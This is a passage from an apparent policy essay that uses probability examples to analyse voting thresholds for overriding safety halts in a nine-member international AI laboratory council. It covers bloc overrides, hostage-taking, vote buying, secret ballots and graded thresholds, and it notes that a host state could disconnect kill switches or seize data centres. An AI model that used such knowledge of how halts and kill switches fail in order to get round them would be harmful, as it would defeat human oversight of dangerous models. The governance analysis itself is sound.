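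Exclusion from one vote also leaves A free to retaliate in others. Painot argues that under Article 7, even if Hungary and Poland could not vote on each other's cases, they could still block unrelated decisions that needed unanimity. A could likewise refuse to approve the laboratory's next budget until the other members lifted the halt. Those members would then hold the override vote without A, but under the threat of losing 40% of their funding.

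## Which rules withstand both abuses?

The founders of a joint laboratory must choose a voting rule before they know which abuse they will face. A bloc of impatient governments may try to override one halt despite the evidence, and a single government may be able to sell its vote during the next. Two hypothetical cases show how the council of nine would cope under each threshold.

In the warranted-halt case, the model is dangerous, but the halted state and three allies vote to restart it whatever the tests found. The other five members judge the evidence independently, and each is right 70% of the time. In the mistaken-halt case, the model is safe. The halted state votes yes, one hostage-taker votes no until somebody meets its demand, and the other seven judge independently with the same accuracy.

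The bloc starts with four votes. If an override needs *q* votes, it passes when at least *q* − 4 of the five independent members misread the evidence. Each does so with probability 0.3, so the chance that exactly *j* of them do is

(5 choose *j*) × 0.3^*j* × 0.7^(5 − *j*).

With a threshold of six, at least two must misread it. The chance of that is 47%, because there is a 17% chance that nobody does and a 36% chance that exactly one does. In the mistaken-halt case, an override needs at least *q* − 1 of the seven independent members to be right. With a threshold of six, that means at least five, and the chance is 65%.

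| Votes needed, out of nine | Warranted halt lifted (bloc of four) | Mistaken halt lifted (one hostage-taker) | Mistaken halt lifted (two hostage-takers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| 6 | 47% | 65% | 42% |
| 7 | 16% | 33% | 12% |
| 8 | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

A good rule would rarely lift the warranted halt and usually lift the mistaken one, but none of these rules does both. The percentages only illustrate how the rules differ, since the blocs and the 70% accuracy are assumptions.

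Suppose the two cases are equally likely and there is one hostage-taker. Raising the threshold from six votes to seven is then worthwhile if a wrongful restart does at least slightly more harm than a needless halt, and raising it from seven to eight is worthwhile if it does at least about 1.9 times as much. If it does ten times as much, as in several earlier examples, every threshold does more harm than having no override at all. This result comes from pairing a strong bloc with a determined holdout, and from assuming that members vote without talking to each other.

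As the previous section showed, excluding the halted state without lowering the number of votes required has the same effect as raising the threshold by one. With six votes needed, the warranted halt is lifted only if at least three of the five independent members err, and the mistaken one only if at least six of the seven judge correctly. The chances of lifting them are therefore 16% and 33% respectively, the same as under a seven-vote rule.

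### A second holdout, an excluded rival and a 52% vote

A second hostage-taker reduces the chance of lifting a mistaken halt most at the higher thresholds. The chance falls from 87% to 74% under a five-vote rule and from 33% to 12% under a seven-vote rule. If eight votes are needed, two hostage-takers can keep any halt in place.

If the hostage-taker is a recognised rival of the halted state and always votes no, the treaty could exclude both from the vote. This matters most under unanimity, where the other seven members could then lift the halt. The chance of lifting a halt rises from zero to 8% if the halt is mistaken and from zero to 0.8% if it is warranted.

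Weighted votes change the results much more. Suppose state A has 52% of the votes, the share that Forethought's draft gives the United States, and the other eight members have 6% each. An override needs two-thirds of the votes, so A needs three partners to lift a halt, and the other members cannot lift one without A.

The outcome then depends mostly on A's role. If A is the halted state, A and its three allies have 70% of the votes and lift every warranted halt. If A is an impartial judge, the council lifts 30% of warranted halts and 69% of mistaken ones. These rates nearly match A's own error rate and accuracy, respectively. If A is the hostage-taker, the council never lifts a mistaken halt.

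Excluding A from votes on its own project would help if the treaty also removed A's votes from the total. An override would then need two-thirds of the remaining 48 points, which takes six of the other eight members and gives the same results as the seven-vote rule. Forethought defends limiting the other countries' influence to a relatively small number of decisions because this makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. Those decisions would have to include overrides of halts to A's own projects, or the other members would have no protection.

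### What shared evidence and discussion would change

The table assumes that the independent members make separate mistakes. If they instead all follow one test report that is right 70% of the time, they vote together. The council then lifts 30% of warranted halts at any threshold from five to nine, and 70% of mistaken halts at any threshold from five to eight.

A less extreme assumption is that the evidence points the wrong way 10% of the time and each member reads it correctly 75% of the time, so each member is still right 70% of the time overall. The chance of lifting a warranted halt then rises from 16% to 18% under a seven-vote rule, from 3% to 8% under an eight-vote rule, and from 0.2% to 2.5% under unanimity. High thresholds therefore lose much of their apparent safety when the evidence may mislead everyone at once.

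Adding members would not solve this. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. With the 10% figure above, that limit is 90%. But correlation can also help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Ladha that majorities can become more accurate when groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. A council could try to achieve this by having members rely on evaluators who use different methods.

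Honest discussion would change the figures most. Suppose the independent members pool their readings of the evidence, know whose claims to disregard, and agree on a burden of proof of 10. They then all vote for a restart if the readings in favour outnumber those against by at least three, and otherwise all vote against it. In the warranted-halt case, the five need a 4–1 or 5–0 split in favour, which happens 3% of the time. In the mistaken-halt case, the seven need at least 5–2, which happens 65% of the time. Without discussion, the corresponding figures under the seven-vote rule were 16% and 33%, so discussion improves both results.

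The figures of 3% and 65% are the same for every threshold from five to eight. Gerardi and Yariv (2007) prove a similar result for juries in general in *Deliberative voting*. If jurors deliberate first, all voting rules except the two kinds of unanimity rule have the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Once everyone plans to vote as the discussion suggests, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so the exact threshold matters much less.

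Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with either common or conflicting interests. The rules led to significantly different outcomes when the groups could not deliberate. Deliberation greatly reduced those differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule. This is encouraging, but the subjects, unlike government delegates, were not under instructions about what to say.

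Even with good discussion, founders should prefer a threshold of six or seven votes to one of five or eight. A five-vote rule fails if the bloc gains a fifth member, because the bloc can then override a halt without the other four members. An eight-vote rule fails if a second hostage-taker appears. A six- or seven-vote rule can withstand either change.

The treaty could also require a supermajority to end the testing and discussion. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that repeatedly chooses between deciding and gathering more information. They find that impatient members undermine a simple majority more easily than a supermajority. In a laboratory, however, a hostage-taker could use the supermajority rule to keep asking for more tests.

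### Buying votes cheaply

The independent members in these cases might also sell their votes, and a buyer might not have to pay more for six votes than for one. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider may be able to control a committee for almost nothing if it can pay more for decisive votes.

The working-paper version, Dal Bó (2004), gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green area from three neighbours on terrible terms and needs two of them to agree. The developer offers each neighbour a penny to vote yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green if that neighbour's vote is decisive.

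The same scheme could work on a council that needs six votes. Suppose a company owns the halted model, and a restart would cost each of the nine governments €30 million in added risk. The company offers each government a token payment for a yes vote, plus €30 million if that vote is decisive. A government that expects the restart to fail can take the token payment and lose nothing. One that expects it to pass anyway will bear the loss however it votes, so it is better off with the payment. If its vote is decisive, the extra €30 million covers the loss. Each government therefore does better by voting yes, whatever it expects the others to do.

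All nine governments vote yes, so no single vote is decisive. The company makes nine token payments for a decision that costs the members €270 million. Dal Bó finds that this works for a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity, even if every member opposes the proposal. Talking beforehand does not help unless the members can make binding agreements, because a member that agrees to vote no still does better by voting yes. The 9–0 vote to restart would therefore be no evidence that the model is safe, although such a vote would usually look like strong evidence.

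Unanimity protects the council from someone buying a restart but makes delay cheap to buy. When all nine members agree, every yes vote is decisive, so the company would have to pay the full €270 million. A rival that wants a mistaken halt to continue can approach only two members. It offers each a small sum to vote no, plus full compensation if that member casts the only no vote. Both vote no, so neither vote is decisive and the rival pays only the two small sums.

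Dal Bó's scheme requires a buyer that can observe every vote and make and keep complicated promises. He also says that free capture disappears when several buyers compete, although it can survive if buyers must pay to compete. A government or company might struggle to put such an offer in writing, since it would probably have to disguise the payment as aid or investment.

Simpler offers can still be cheap. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) consider a buyer that can pay members only for voting yes, regardless of how the others vote. All the members oppose the proposal, but each privately knows how much it would lose. On a committee of three that needs two votes, with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, buying exactly two votes costs 2, but buying all three costs about 0.89 because each member thinks its vote is less likely to matter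 and accepts a smaller payment.

Applying their formula to the council of nine gives a total price of 1.3 under a five-vote rule, 1.6 under six, 2.1 under seven, 3.1 under eight and 9 under unanimity. The members' combined loss averages 4.5, so any threshold below unanimity would let a buyer pay less than the harm the purchase causes. Raising the threshold raises the price, but most of the increase comes from requiring the ninth vote.

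A buyer can also exploit members' expectations about each other's votes. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa suggests that he tried to persuade jurors he had already bought the rest. A juror who believes this has little reason to refuse a small bribe. Competition between buyers may also produce large majorities. A well-known model, described in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), predicts that lobbies will often buy more votes than they need.

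One protection depends on having members whose votes outsiders cannot buy. If two of the nine would never sell, a buyer under a seven-vote rule needs every other member's vote and must compensate each of them in full. A six-vote rule that excludes the halted state from voting has the same effect if the halted state is not one of the two. Founders would still have to guess which governments were incorruptible.

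### Secret and public votes

A secret ballot stops a buyer from checking who voted yes, so the buyer cannot pay extra for decisive votes. The buyer can still promise to pay governments if the halt ends. In the earlier example, the buyer would have to promise six members at least €30 million each, or €180 million in total, instead of a few token payments.

Public voting raises the price of a vote in a different way, because a minister who votes for a bad restart may lose office and a buyer has to compensate for that as well. Suppose this political damage is worth €5 million to each government. If six votes are needed, the company can buy seven and pay each member only for the political damage, since none of the seven is decisive, for a total of €35 million. Secrecy would still make the votes much more expensive.

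If the political damage were more than six times the loss from the restart, the scheme would no longer be cheaper than paying six governments in full. Buying a public vote would then cost as much as buying a secret one under Dal Bó's assumptions, and citizens could vote out the ministers responsible. He recommends secrecy unless pressure on individual members is strong and well informed. That condition may be hard to meet in a laboratory where the test results are classified.

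Secrecy seriously weakens protection against hostage-taking because the council cannot require each member that blocks a restart to sign a written objection without revealing its vote. The council could seal the records and publish them several years later, but a vote buyer could wait until then to pay.

A secret ballot may not stay secret if votes have different weights. If A has 52% of the votes and the published result is 58% to 42%, everyone knows that A was on the winning side. In *B-Privacy*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025) simulated secret ballots on 3,844 past proposals from decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups that often weight votes by members' holdings of a digital token. They found that the totals alone revealed a significant share of individual votes.

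One proposed defense is to add random noise to the published totals while keeping the winner correct. Among proposals where changing the result would take at least five voters, this made bribery about four times as expensive on average. It helped much less where a few voters held most of the votes, as A does. Publishing only whether the override passed would conceal more, but outsiders could not tell whether the council had been nearly unanimous or had barely reached the threshold.

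Buyers can also pay people not to vote. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) shows that when the ballot is secret, a buyer does best to pay lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay home. More people may vote against their own preferences under a secret ballot than under an open one. The 2009 version adds that secrecy may lower the cost of buying an election.

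On the council of nine, an absence counts as a no, so paying an opponent to stay away does not help a restart pass. But a rival that wants to prolong a halt could pay supporters of a restart to miss the meeting, and could easily see whether they came. Requiring every member to attend and cast a ballot would prevent this. A paid member could still cast a blank or negative ballot, but the buyer could not verify it.

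### Combining the rules

Since no single threshold deals with both abuses, founders might combine several rules. Each combination reduces one abuse and creates an opening for another.

A qualified majority with exclusion mainly reduces frivolous overrides, but it also gives each holdout more leverage and gives governments a reason to fight over which state counts as halted.

Requiring a minimum number of blockers helps against hostage-taking by a large member. With equal votes, it only restates the threshold, since requiring four blockers means six members can lift a halt. But if A holds 52% of the votes, the threshold is two-thirds, and A is the hostage-taker, requiring three blockers raises the chance of lifting a mistaken halt from zero to 33%, and requiring four raises it to 65%.

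Requiring a minimum number of blockers may let small members restart a dangerous run against A's judgement. Suppose A is impartial and the bloc consists of four small states. The chance of a wrongful override rises from 30% to 36% with a minimum of three blockers, and to 54% with a minimum of four. Three therefore looks like the better compromise in this example. A could still look for two small allies to help it block, and it has plenty to offer them.

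A threshold that falls from seven votes to six after 60 days limits how long a holdout can sell its vote, but also rewards a bloc for waiting. If members read the evidence the same way before and after the change, the results will eventually match those of a six-vote rule.

Repeated votes make the problem worse. If members judge the evidence afresh each time and the council votes once under each threshold, the chance of lifting a warranted halt at least once is 56%, compared with 47% under a single six-vote ballot. Even if the threshold stays at seven, three fresh ballots give the bloc a 41% chance. The treaty should allow another vote only after new tests or repairs, so that a bloc cannot keep calling votes until enough independent members wrongly vote to lift the halt.

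Requiring more votes to override graver halts gives the strongest protection where a wrong restart would do the most harm. For example, the council might need six votes to resume training on an isolated system, seven to resume using a model inside the laboratory and eight to release its weights. Forethought's draft treats releasing weights as a major decision, though it has only two classes of decision. Graded thresholds also limit hostage-taking over smaller halts, because overriding those halts takes fewer votes.

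The dispute then moves to how serious the halt is. If five votes can reclassify a grave halt as a minor one, the bloc of four has an 83% chance of winning that first vote, assuming the independent members treat reclassification like a vote on the halt. A reclassification should therefore need as many votes as the halt's original class. If the safety authority chooses the class, it could label every halt grave to protect its decisions. It would help to write clear criteria before the halt, such as whether staff can undo the action and whether the model can reach outside computers.

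Members could also split a risky restart into small steps. A bloc might ask for one more day of training, then a limited internal trial, then a larger one, with each step needing only the lower threshold. To prevent this, the council could vote on the whole plan at once, using the threshold for its riskiest step. With a threshold of eight votes, though, a single hostage-taker leaves the council only an 8% chance of lifting a mistaken halt. Founders who set the threshold that high for releasing weights should expect the safety authority, in practice, to decide when most of those halts end.

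### What no threshold can prevent

Under any threshold, a large funder can threaten to withhold its money until the other members lift a halt. Raising the threshold from six votes to seven would only require the funder to pressure one more government. The members could reduce this threat by paying a year or two of contributions in advance into an account that the laboratory controls, but the funder may be reluctant to give up that much influence.

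Physical control is a greater problem. The kill switches in Forethought's draft might work if the United States suddenly seized the data centres on its territory, but a host with enough time and physical access could probably disconnect them, and a council vote would then not turn the machines off.

Splitting the keys to the model's weights gives the other members more protection. But the weights must be usable while the model runs, so a seizure at that moment might expose them unless the hardware kept them encrypted. The host could also use the computers to train a new model without anyone else's keys.

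A state might instead respond to a halt by continuing its work elsewhere. Under the draft, members promise not to train models using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Countries that break the rules lose their share of the profits and are cut out of AI-related trade. But the United States has a veto over major decisions, including enforcement, and could use it to block action against itself.

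The other founders would have some leverage outside the council. Several of them help supply the equipment used to make advanced chips, and Forethought suggests that they could threaten to withhold it to persuade the United States to join. They could make the same threat if the United States later ignored a halt. Withholding the equipment would slow the construction of new data centres, but the chips already in the seized data centres would keep working.
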